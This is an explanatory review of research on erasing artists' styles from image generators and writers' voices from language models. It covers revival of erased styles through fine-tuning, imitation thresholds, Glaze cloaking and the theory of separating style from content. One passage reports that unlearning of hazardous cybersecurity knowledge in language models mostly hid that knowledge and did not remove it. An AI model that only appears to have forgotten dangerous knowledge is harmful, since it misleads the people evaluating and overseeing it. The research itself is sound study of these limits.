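People routinely fine-tune published image models for their own purposes. If this training undoes an erasure, the erased concept can return without anyone trying to recover it. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) reports that George and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning undid every erasure method they examined, even when the new training data was unrelated to the erased concept.

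Aladawi and colleagues compared one erased style, Van Gogh, with one erased object, a golf ball, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained each edited model in stages, starting with pictures of things close to the erased concept and moving to more distant ones, and tested it at checkpoints numbered 0 to 9. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and its CLIP score was close to the original model's.

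| Method | Van Gogh before training | Van Gogh at peak | Golf ball before training | Golf ball at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | about 5% | 71.4% (revived at checkpoint 6) | about 5% | 75.0% (revived at checkpoint 1) |
| ESD-x | about 5% | 19% | about 5% | 55.0% (revived at checkpoint 4) |
| UCE | 11% | 24% | 80% (erasure failed) | 95% |
| Receler | 0% | 0% | about 5% | 20% |

By this definition, Van Gogh's style returned only after ESD-u, and much later than the golf ball, which needed just 50 training images. But it partly returned after two other methods without reaching the 30% threshold. Recognition of his style roughly doubled after UCE and nearly quadrupled after ESD-x. Only Receler kept it at zero, but it also did the most harm to the styles of similar artists in the tests by Amara and colleagues.

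Aladawi and colleagues suggest that a style returns more slowly than an object because it depends on more parts of the network, which training would have to restore together. The layer-swapping experiment in the CAPE paper gives this explanation little support, since it found only a small difference between styles and objects. The difference in how quickly they return could also come from the particular style and object, since only one of each was tested.

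Their explanation for the difference between the two versions of ESD is more convincing. ESD-u changes weights outside cross-attention, which ordinary fine-tuning also updates, so later training can directly reverse the edit. ESD-x changes only cross-attention and leaves the model's visual knowledge elsewhere intact. Further training therefore undoes ESD-u more easily than ESD-x, whereas the input search undid ESD-x more easily. This means a style can remain in the model even if it doesn't return after training on hundreds of images. Further training tests how stably the model avoids a style, but an input search is a better test of whether the style is still in the model.

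### Attempts to make erasure last

Aladawi and colleagues also tested a defence, Projected Gradient Unlearning, which continues training an edited model for 100 steps under a restriction. It first records how each layer responds to prompts for similar concepts, such as other painters' styles, and finds the main directions in those responses. It then removes the part of every weight update that lies along them:

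g′ = g − gP

Here g is the update that training would normally make to a layer, and P projects it onto the directions that matter for the similar concepts. This lets the defence strengthen the erasure while limiting harm to those concepts. With the defence, the peak for Van Gogh under ESD-u fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, so the style no longer counted as revived.

That is barely below the threshold, and the result depends on how many directions the defence protects. At two of the four settings, the style still returned at checkpoint 8. The projection restricts only the defender's own updates, so whoever trains the model next can move the weights in any direction. The golf ball did return, although later than before, even though the paper describes the projection as a guarantee that later training cannot undo the erasure.

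*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the stronger recent claims of robust erasure. Its method, CeFlune, compares how parts of the network respond to the concept's name and to an empty prompt, then trains only the parts whose responses differ in pattern over the course of generation. The method was tested on prompts for which the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably produced Van Gogh's style. After CeFlune, a classifier did not detect the style in 99% of the pictures, while the score for matching ordinary captions barely fell, from 25.75 to 25.40. The result on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 was also 99%, but the unedited model already failed to show the style in 32.5% of pictures.

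CeFlune also had the lowest average recovery rate of the erasure methods compared, across five attacks and six concepts. One of these attacks keeps the prompt unchanged and searches for a starting noise that brings the concept back. But when Li and colleagues retrained the edited model on Van Gogh's pictures, the share of images without his style fell from 99% to 0% within 100 steps.

CeFlune's two training targets help explain how both results can hold. The first pushes the model's prediction away from the concept when the prompt names it, using nearly the same formula as ESD. The second trains the chosen parts of the model to respond to the name as they would to no prompt. As with ESD, neither target constrains what the model does when the name is absent. Some of the concept's return may also be new learning from the pictures.

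AdvUnlearn kept 72.5% of pictures free of the style after the same retraining. It also seems to have done no other damage in this comparison, since the model scored 25.75 for matching ordinary captions both before and after Van Gogh was erased. But in tests by Amara and colleagues, it badly damaged the styles of similar artists. The two studies used different tests, but together they suggest that a more durable erasure can damage neighbouring styles in ways that a score based on everyday captions would not measure.

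Even an erasure that lasts can leave a trace of what the developer removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) identified erased artistic styles from the changes to a model's weights, with 100% accuracy in nearly every setting tested. For UCE, this held even when the developer had erased twenty styles together. Someone can therefore use the weight changes to work out which style to try to restore.

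## Would leaving an artist's work out of training prevent imitation?

Leaving an artist's work out of the training data would probably prevent a model from imitating the artist when a prompt includes their name. But anyone with about twenty of the artist's pictures could still teach the model the style. This works even on a model trained on almost no art, which makes it harder to interpret experiments in which an erased style returns after further training.

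### How many pictures a model needs

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated the imitation threshold, the number of training images at which a model starts to imitate an artist recognisably. Training many copies of a model on different numbers of pictures by one artist would measure this directly but could cost about $10 million, so they compared different artists within the same model. For 400 classical and 400 modern artists, they counted each artist's pictures in the training data and generated 1,000 images from prompts such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the name. They scored how closely the results matched the artist's real work using CSD, the style-similarity measure trained on art. They then sorted the artists by number of pictures and looked for the first point where the average score jumped.

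| Model | Classical, 2024 estimate | Classical, 2025 estimate | Modern, 2024 estimate | Modern, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 112 | 304 | 198 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 112 | 302 | 198 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 330 | 241 | 292 |
| An earlier latent diffusion model | – | 416 | – | 412 |

The 2024 figures come from the first version of *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* In the later version, the researchers compared generated images with only the ten most similar training pictures and averaged the threshold over many random samples of artists. The estimate for classical artists nearly tripled in two of the models, so this method can't give an estimate much more precise than "a few hundred".

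The threshold describes artists as a group and can't predict when a model will learn to imitate a particular artist. The method assumes that two artists with the same number of pictures are about equally easy to imitate. Verma and colleagues support this by showing that the average difference in score between such artists is close to zero. However, the averages for both groups of artists are slightly negative, so the researchers must have averaged signed differences, and large differences in opposite directions would cancel out.

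A developer who wanted to keep an artist below the threshold would also have to find the artist's pictures in the training data. Verma and colleagues counted only images whose captions gave the artist's full name, and found 19 for the French painter Gustav Adolf Mossa. The model imitated him much better than that number would predict, and another 15,850 images appeared under the surname "Mossa" alone.

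### How many artists a model imitates by name

Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 372 artists with at least 100 works each on WikiArt. Their tool, ArtSavant, includes a classifier that attributes each picture to an artist, and a style counts as recognised if at least half of a set of pictures are attributed to the right artist. On real works held back from the classifier's training, it recognised 89.3% of the artists. Many of the others painted very much like someone else in the collection.

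The researchers then gave three image models the artists' names and the titles of their works. On average, the classifier recognised only 20.2% of the artists from the generated pictures. For sixteen artists, it correctly attributed at least 75% of the imitations of their work. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

This probably understates the problem for illustrators. Under the majority rule, an artist doesn't count as imitated if 40% of the pictures are convincing, although a customer needs only one good picture. The classifier was also trained on real paintings, so it may reject imitations that a customer would accept. The models tested, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, are now old, and Moayeri and colleagues expected that copying might become more common as models improved.

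Still, for most of these artists, typing the name into these models didn't reliably produce their style, so leaving their work out of training would have changed little. It would matter more for someone like Van Gogh, for whom Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 pictures in the training data.

### Teaching styles to a model trained on photographs

People can imitate a less famous artist by fine-tuning a model on the artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. They tested it with four working artists, who each supplied between 26 and 34 private pictures that did not appear in the public training datasets the researchers checked. More than 95% of the other artists they asked to judge the results rated the imitation as successful. The original model had never trained on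 those pictures, although it may have trained on other work by the same four artists and had certainly trained on a lot of other art.

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) removed nearly all of that other art too. They started with a large collection of photographs and deleted every image whose caption contained a word such as "painting" or "cubism". They then deleted images that CLIP matched too closely with such terms, which left 9.11 million. One of the researchers checked a random 10,000 by hand and found art in 71 of them (about 0.7%), mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. If that sample is representative, the whole dataset is unlikely to contain more than about 2,700 paintings. The researchers estimate that the data used for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained over 191 million images of artwork.

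They trained the image-generating parts of their model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, from scratch on this data. For the text encoder they used BERT, a language model trained only on text, because CLIP's training data includes captioned art. BERT's training text may still have mentioned Van Gogh.

They then trained a small adapter, a LoRA, for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings (22 on average). For each painting they wrote a caption C that described only the content, and a second caption C* that added "in the style of V* art", where V* is a new word. The adapter learns by minimising

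‖ε_adapted(x_t, C*, t) − ε‖² + w ‖ε_adapted(x_t, C, t) − ε_original(x_t, C, t)‖²

Here x_t is the painting with noise added, ε is that noise, and the other ε terms are the model's predictions with and without the adapter. The first term teaches the model to reconstruct the painting when the caption includes the style phrase. The second keeps its predictions unchanged when the phrase is absent, so the model has to attach whatever it learns to the phrase. In a test on restyling existing images, adding the second term raised the CSD style score from 0.14 to 0.29.

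The adapted model's new pictures had an average style score of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. In a separate comparison, raters chose which of two generated pictures better matched the style of three real works, and they preferred the adapted model's picture 76.2% of the time. The adapted model followed the content of the prompt slightly less well (0.21 against 0.26).

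This comparison favours the adapter, which had trained on a hand-picked, consistent set of paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name, which might cover decades of changing work. The style score also measures similarity to the artist's example paintings, apparently the same ones the adapter trained on. In a fairer test, where both models had the same kind of adapter, raters judged them about equal.

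Art in the training data helps with some methods of imitation. StyleAligned, which needs no further training, shares the attention features of one reference picture with the new picture as the model generates it. When raters compared StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion with the adapted photograph model, they chose the photograph model only 31.5% of the time. StyleAligned also had the higher style score, 0.47 against 0.34. But StyleAligned did badly on the photograph model, as did StyleID, another method that needs no training. The table gives style scores from a smaller test with five artists.

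| Method | Model trained on photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, trained on about 15 paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned, one reference picture | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID, one reference picture | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Removing nearly all art from the training data therefore makes imitation somewhat harder. Someone who could have used a single picture now needs perhaps fifteen or twenty and a short training run. But a developer who left out only one painter would still have a model trained on thousands of others, and StyleAligned would probably work with that model almost as well as before.

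The artist Alan Kenny let the researchers train an adapter on 11 of his works. He thought the results were weak in composition, but said "I see me in them, yes, very strongly" and expected people who knew his work to recognise it too.

### Why so few pictures are enough

Verma and colleagues' threshold of several hundred pictures is compatible with these results because it applies to a different kind of training. Ren and colleagues trained each adapter for 1,000 steps on five pictures at a time, so with 22 paintings they used each one about 230 times. In ordinary training, an artist's pictures are scattered among billions of others. Verma and colleagues imitated those conditions by mixing photographs of ten newly prominent politicians into 10,000 other images and fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the mixture once. The threshold was then about 250 photographs per person, close to the 234 they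 had estimated for politicians without fine-tuning. They didn't repeat this check with artists' styles.

The model also seems to learn much of what a style requires from the photographs. Ren and colleagues estimated which training images most influenced particular results. For an imitation of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the adapter's examples, but for imitations of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs. A model that has learned colour, outline and texture from photographs may need only a few paintings to learn how a particular artist combines them.

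A model can produce something like a painting style without any examples of art. In *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, Abrahamsen and Yao (2023) trained a program to turn photographs into paintings using a limited set of simulated brush strokes, and a second network to reconstruct each photograph from its painting. The program had to simplify the scene but keep it recognisable, and the results look painted. Abrahamsen and Yao weren't trying to match a particular artist, but their work suggests that some painterly features come from the medium. A model trained without Van Gogh could therefore still produce visible, directional brushwork.

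### What it means when an erased style comes back

In *Opt-In Art*, Blank Canvas Diffusion learned to imitate Van Gogh from a small set of paintings, although it had no stored Van Gogh style to recover. This seriously weakens an argument from several studies, which fine-tuned an edited model on pictures in the erased style and treated the style's return as a sign that it was still stored. The edited model may instead have learned the style again from those pictures.

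To tell relearning from recovery, researchers need to run the same test on a retain-only model, with the same pictures and training settings, and measure the style at regular intervals. If n is the number of training steps each model needs to reach a chosen level of imitation, the result could be expressed as

saving = 1 − n_edited / n_retain-only

Suppose the retain-only model needs 400 training steps to learn the style. If the edited model needs only 40, the saving is 0.9, which is good evidence that the erasure left most of the style in place. If it also needs 400, the saving is zero, and the style's return doesn't show whether the edited model still stored it. If it needs 800, the saving is negative because the edit made the style harder to learn than it is for a model that never saw it. The edit may also have made similar styles harder to learn.

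CeFlune's erasure of Van Gogh held up fairly well against other attacks but disappeared within 100 steps of training on his pictures. It isn't clear whether that is fast, because the experiment had no retain-only model for comparison. Comparing it with the 1,000 steps that Ren and colleagues used to train their adapters doesn't settle the question, because they chose that number in advance and didn't report when each style first became recognisable. The two experiments also updated different parts of different models.

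Blank Canvas Diffusion would be the wrong control for a version of Stable Diffusion edited to remove Van Gogh's style. Its training data left out Monet and Munch as well as Van Gogh, and a model trained on similar painters should learn his style faster than one trained only on photographs. The comparison would therefore overstate how much of Van Gogh's style the edited model had retained.

Training a separate full-size model without each artist's work would take a lot of computing, but researchers could use smaller models. Training Blank Canvas Diffusion took 11,432 hours of processor time, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. At that scale, researchers could train one model with a painter's work and one without it, erase the painter's style from the first, and compare how quickly each learns the style. A rougher test, which would need less computing, is to time how long the edited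 model takes to learn the style of an equally distinctive artist whose work is too new or too private to have been in its training data.

The objection applies less to tests that leave the weights unchanged. Ren and colleagues also ran textual inversion, which searches for an artificial word, on the Van Gogh paintings they had used for the adapter. It reproduced his style in Stable Diffusion but not in the photograph model. Unlike an adapter, an artificial word can't add to what a model is able to draw. This supports Lu and colleagues' use of such searches to show that many edited models still contain the erased concept.

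However, the evidence is only a few example pictures for one painter, and the two models have different text encoders. A retain-only model that knew other Post-Impressionists might also get close to Van Gogh with the right artificial word, so the search needs the same control. A failed search also doesn't prove that a model has no knowledge of art, although Ren and colleagues draw that conclusion. The same kind of search mostly failed on the model edited with task vectors, yet that model could still fill in part of *The Starry Night*.

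### Cloaking pictures before publishing them

Artists can't control what developers leave out of training, and most need to show their work online to find customers. Some therefore alter their files before posting them. Glaze, a tool from Shan and colleagues, adds a "cloak" of small changes that people barely notice but that distort what a model learns from the picture.

Earlier cloaks, designed to prevent face recognition, worked poorly on art. They changed everything the model detects in a picture, including the objects and their positions, so most of the permitted change went to features unrelated to style. Shan and colleagues wanted to change only the style, but could find no clear mathematical definition of it. They expected any definition to vary between styles, since Impressionism probably depends more on colour and Cubism more on shape.

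Glaze gets around this by using an example instead of a definition. It first makes a copy of the artwork in a clearly different style, such as an oil painting by Van Gogh, with the same subject and layout. It then looks for a small change δ to the original x that makes the two look alike to the model:

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(copy)‖² + α × max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Φ turns a picture into the features that an image model works with. The second term penalises the cloak if the visible change, measured by LPIPS, exceeds a limit p. The two pictures have roughly the same content, so their features should differ mostly in style. A model that trains on many cloaked pictures then associates the artist's name with the wrong style.

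In tests by Glaze's developers with Stable Diffusion, raters judged the protection successful 94.3% of the time for the four working artists, compared with 4.6% without Glaze. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures, the figure was still 87.2%. Over 92% of the artists surveyed thought the changes were small enough not to spoil the work.

Independent tests, including work by Honig and Rando of ETH Zurich, found that existing cloaks do not reliably prevent imitation. Artists also can't cloak copies that other people have already downloaded. About twenty pictures are enough to teach a model a style, so an established artist has probably published too many.

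## Can style be separated from content in principle?

Glaze works from pairs of pictures that show the same subject in different styles. Theory suggests that separating style from content requires some extra information like this, because pictures alone don't determine which features are style and which are content. Even with such information, if an artist's style and subjects tend to go together, no edit can remove every clue to the style and leave the subjects intact.

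### Pictures alone don't reveal the boundary

Suppose a generator makes each picture from two independent numbers, c for the subject and s for the style, each drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve). Now define

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as c and s. A second generator could take u and v, convert them back to c and s, and draw the same pictures just as often as the first. But changing u alone would change both the subject and the style. Someone who saw only the pictures could not tell which generator had made them, and would have no reason to prefer c and s to u and v.

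Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many such mixtures produce exactly the same data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers couldn't tell without labels which models had separated the factors well.

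Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility of separation in practice, since real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. Erasure methods also have labels, usually the artist's name, but the choice of labels determines what counts as style. As with CLIP scores, Van Gogh's name covers his sunflowers and cypresses as well as his brushwork, so there is no particular reason to expect a method that relies on it to separate them.

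### Learning from two versions of one picture

Pairs of pictures are more informative. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, defined content as whatever stays the same between two versions of a picture, and style as whatever may change. In one version of their result, a network g turns each picture into a code by minimising

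E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

Here x and x̃ are the two versions, and H is entropy, which measures how varied the codes are. The first term rewards giving both versions the same code, and the second stops the network from giving every picture the same code. With unlimited data, the code contains all the information about content and nothing else, provided that:

- both versions have exactly the same content, and every aspect of style has some chance of changing
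- content may influence style, but style doesn't influence content
- essentially every combination of content and style can occur
- a picture determines its content and style uniquely.

The filters in *UnlearnCanvas* nearly meet the first condition because they render the same photograph in many styles. Real paintings rarely show the same scene in different styles. Van Gogh's copies after Jean-François Millet are among the closest examples, because Millet had already chosen the subject and composition. The other conditions are also doubtful for Van Gogh. He never painted an airplane, and if he chose cypresses partly because they suited his curving strokes, then his style influenced his content. The cypresses belong to the style on Goodman's account, but this method would classify them as content if they appeared in both versions.

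Style and content can remain dependent even when these conditions are met. In a simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict 7% of the variation in style from the learned content code when all the variables were independent, 37% when variables within each group were correlated, and 80% when style also depended on content. The code still captured 99% of the content. So even if a model kept only a correctly isolated content code, it could often predict much of the style that used to go with it.

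### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure starts from labelled examples and edits a model's internal representation of each one. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the smallest edit that stops linear predictors from learning a label. A linear predictor multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score.

Let X be the representation and Z the label, with Z = 1 for Van Gogh and 0 for other artists. Belrose and colleagues proved that these statements are equivalent:

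- no linear predictor of Z has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (a family of error measures that includes the usual ones for training classifiers)
- the average of X is the same for both values of Z
- Cov(X, Z) = 0, meaning that no coordinate of X rises or falls with Z on average.

An edit of the form r(x) = Px + b therefore works exactly when P Cov(X, Z) = 0. Many matrices P satisfy this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least on average.

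In an invented example, 100 pictures each show either a cypress or a street. Half are by Van Gogh and half by other artists. Two numbers represent each picture, one for its subject (1 for a cypress, −1 for a street) and one for its style (1 for Van Gogh, −1 for the others). Most of the Van Goghs show cypresses, and most of the other pictures show streets.

| Picture | Number of pictures | Before (subject, style) | After LEACE |
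|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, cypress | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Van Gogh, street | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Other artist, cypress | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Other artist, street | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Setting the style number to zero isn't enough, because the subject number would still average 0.6 for Van Gogh and −0.6 for the others. LEACE also subtracts 0.6 times the style number from the subject number, so that both groups average zero. A linear predictor trained on the edited numbers would then give every picture a 50% chance of being by Van Gogh. But the edit also damages the content. Van Gogh's cypresses and the other artists' streets differed by 2 on the subject number before the edit, but differ by only 0.8 after it. With some noise in the representations, a classifier would start to confuse them.

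The style can also still be identified, since the values −1.6 and 0.4 always mean Van Gogh, while −0.4 and 1.6 always mean another artist. A neural network could learn this rule and classify every picture correctly. Even counting every value above zero as Van Gogh would be right for 80% of the pictures. LEACE doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee concerns a linear predictor's average loss, not the share of pictures that a cut-off sorts correctly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every nonlinear method without destroying other information is intractable unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

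In one experiment, they erased linear information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), which run through the whole output as a style does, from every layer of several language models. The smallest LLaMA model's average prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A model may therefore rely almost everywhere on a property that occupies only a few directions.

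### Should the cypresses count as style?

The example also gives a precise form to the earlier question of whether a model without Van Gogh's style may still paint his favourite subjects. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, divided the covariance that LEACE removes into two parts:

Cov(X, Z) = average covariance within each subject + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of pictures that show a cypress, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of cypress and street pictures, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are Van Gogh's shares of each. The last term is the part of the covariance that comes from the subject. In the example, the formula gives

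(0.3, 0.5) = (0, 0.32) + (0.3, 0.18)

A developer who counts cypresses as content could remove only the within-subject part, which in the example means setting the style number to zero and leaving the subject number unchanged. Nobody could then distinguish Van Gogh's cypresses from other cypresses, although a cypress would still suggest Van Gogh. A developer who agrees with Goodman would want to remove that clue too, and would have to accept the damage to the subject.

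No linear edit can satisfy both developers. He and colleagues proved that if the subject and the artist are associated, an edited representation can't meet LEACE's condition both overall and within each subject unless it also loses all linear information about the subject. A similar result holds for perfect erasure, where even nonlinear methods can't predict the artist from the representation. If such a representation keeps any information about the subject, someone who already knows the subject can learn something about the artist from it.

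The experiments used medical images and photographs of faces, but not art. In chest X-rays, the goal was to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving signs of a collapsed lung, although the two often occur together. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the edited data was worse at predicting chest tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. A common privacy test would count that as success, but the attacker could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. An eraser that targeted chest-tube information within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, but it did not clearly leak less information about the tubes.

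*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what any perfect erasure can keep. If Y is the edited representation, then

if I(Y; Z) = 0, then I(Y; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z is known. At best, the edit keeps everything about the picture that the artist's identity doesn't determine. The paper hypothesizes that an edit can reach this limit only if the groups have the same set of probabilities, possibly in a different order.

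The cypress example meets that condition, since both groups split 80 to 20, and the limit is about 0.72 bits per picture. An edit could reach this limit by giving one code to Van Gogh's cypresses and the other artists' streets, and a second code to everything else. The first code would then cover 80% of each group's pictures, so the code would reveal nothing about the artist. But it would also reveal nothing about the subject, because each code covers equal numbers of cypresses and streets. The bound measures how much information survives, whether or not that information is useful.

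### Separation with more supervision

Recent methods separate style from content better by adding assumptions or labelled examples. StyleDecoupler, which Jia and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses CLIP's features for style and content together, and uses DINOv2, a network trained only on images, as a reference for content. Generated text descriptions of style and content supplement both. It then subtracts part of the overlap:

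s_pure = s − α × (projection of s onto c), rescaled to length 1

Here s is the combined style vector, c is the content vector, and α is 1 minus their similarity, with a minimum of zero. StyleDecoupler therefore subtracts little when the two vectors are very similar. Jia and colleagues designed it this way to preserve real links between style and content.

In the WikiArt search test, StyleDecoupler succeeded 63.6% of the time, about five points more than plain CLIP. CLIP with text descriptions but no content reference reached 62.1%, so the content reference added only 1.5 points. DINOv2 alone, the supposedly content-only network, succeeded 40.0% of the time. Either DINOv2 still detects style or a painting's subject is a strong clue to its style. StyleDecoupler only measures style and doesn't remove it from a generator.

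*CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) edits a generator by dividing the effect of a concept's name into four components and removing the one that stays stable when the starting noise changes but varies when the text changes. This is a reasonable way to find what the name contributes, but both Van Gogh's brushwork and his sunflowers could pass this test, so it doesn't clearly separate style from content.

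*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) provides stronger evidence for separation. Its method, DMU, is designed to block an object in some styles while keeping it in others. DMU averages the model's internal features for the object in permitted styles, then trains the model to move its features towards that average for permitted object-style combinations and away from it for forbidden ones. The table gives percentage results on *UnlearnCanvas* after six removals.

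| Method | Object not recognised in forbidden styles | Object recognised in permitted styles | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, one removal at a time | 100.0 | 11.9 | 24.0 |
| UCE, all at once | 82.3 | 57.0 | 48.0 |
| DMU, one removal at a time | 91.1 | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| DMU, all at once | 87.1 | 89.4 | 85.6 |

DMU is much more selective than ESD or UCE, so entanglement in the original model doesn't make selective edits impossible. But DMU was trained on pictures of the objects in every style, and those styles are uniform filters. A developer trying to remove a real painter's style has no such set of pictures. DMU also counts as successful when the *object* becomes unrecognisable in a forbidden style, whereas an artist would usually want the model to produce a recognisable dog without the artist's style.

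### Why tidy neurons don't make a style compact

Research in 2026 on individual neurons has made neural networks look more orderly. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's activations. Many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, as with a well-known image neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading, and estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative activations are counted separately.

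In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was readable even though it wasn't stored in one place.

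A style is likely to be at least as spread out. Van Gogh's might depend on separate neurons that each respond to a single feature, such as curved lines, strong yellows or night skies. Other painters use these features too, so deleting all the neurons would damage those painters' styles, while deleting only a few would leave most of Van Gogh's intact. This would fit the earlier finding that erasing a style depends on about 11 of 16 cross-attention layers.

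How compact a property is also depends on whether we count neurons or directions. Suppose a style slightly raises the activity of 10,000 neurons, all by the same amount. A linear edit can remove the style because it is a single direction, but switching off 100 of the neurons would remove only 1% of it. The single direction that Chen and colleagues found for Monet's style in the text encoder could be spread across many coordinates in this way. Removing such a direction also changes any content that correlates with it, however few neurons it involves.

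Larger models may not make the search easier. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Readable neurons may be more useful for checking whether a property has been erased than for erasing it. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap used them to examine language models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A similar check for a painter's style would first have to identify the combination of neurons that makes up the style, which again requires someone to decide whether subjects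 such as the cypresses are part of it.

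## Can a writing voice be removed from a language model?

There is much less evidence about removing a writer's voice from a language model than about removing a painter's style from an image model. In a 2026 experiment, unlearning stopped a small model from reciting passages by Dutch authors, but its text still resembled theirs slightly more than the original model's did. Language models also have a default tone when nobody requests a style. Developers can suppress the best-known phrases of this tone with little damage, but it also depends on very common words they cannot ban.

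### How to measure a voice

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and scholars mostly use it to work out who wrote a disputed text. It relies heavily on function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which writers use in every sentence, whatever the subject. One standard measure, Burrows' Delta, takes the n commonest words in a collection and compares how often two texts use each of them:

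Δ = (1/n) Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|

Here z_i(A) is how many standard deviations the frequency of word i in text A is above or below the collection's average. A small Δ suggests that the same person wrote both texts.

Language models offer another method, called predictive comparison. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model saw about 643,000 tokens by its author. The researchers then measured each model's average loss on books they had held back:

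L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss is lower when the model predicts the text better. Over ten repetitions with different samples, the model trained on a book's author always had the lowest loss, so this method attributed every book correctly. The method also supported the accepted view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book.

In tests by Stropkay and colleagues, the models reliably distinguished five of the eight authors from function words alone, six from content words alone, and three from parts of speech alone. An author's subjects and vocabulary are therefore as much of a clue as the function words, which fits Goodman's view that what an author writes about can be part of the style.

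The method works because small differences accumulate. Suppose each token in a text is, on average, 1% more probable given one author's habits than another's. No reader would notice this in a single sentence. But the ratios multiply, so a text of 500 tokens is about 145 times (1.01⁵⁰⁰) more probable given the first author's habits, and a text of 1,000 tokens about 21,000 times. Deleting a few characteristic words would barely change these figures.

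### How well language models imitate authors

If a model imitates a voice poorly, it may have little of that voice to remove. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models available in January 2026 imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. They gave each model three reviews by one person and asked it to review a different kind of product in the same style. They then measured the distance between each imitation and the originals, using a separate network trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. They counted an imitation as successful if this distance was below the cut-off that best separated pairs of real reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

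Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. The standard was fair because the researchers had chosen people so that each person's reviews were all within the cut-off of one another.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples. Comparing each person's own reviews with one another produced only 58 such matches. In one case Gemini kept nearly a whole sentence about a kitchen appliance and changed "the Proctor-Silex" to "the off-brand torture device". A longer prompt that told the models not to copy reduced the number of matches only to 690.

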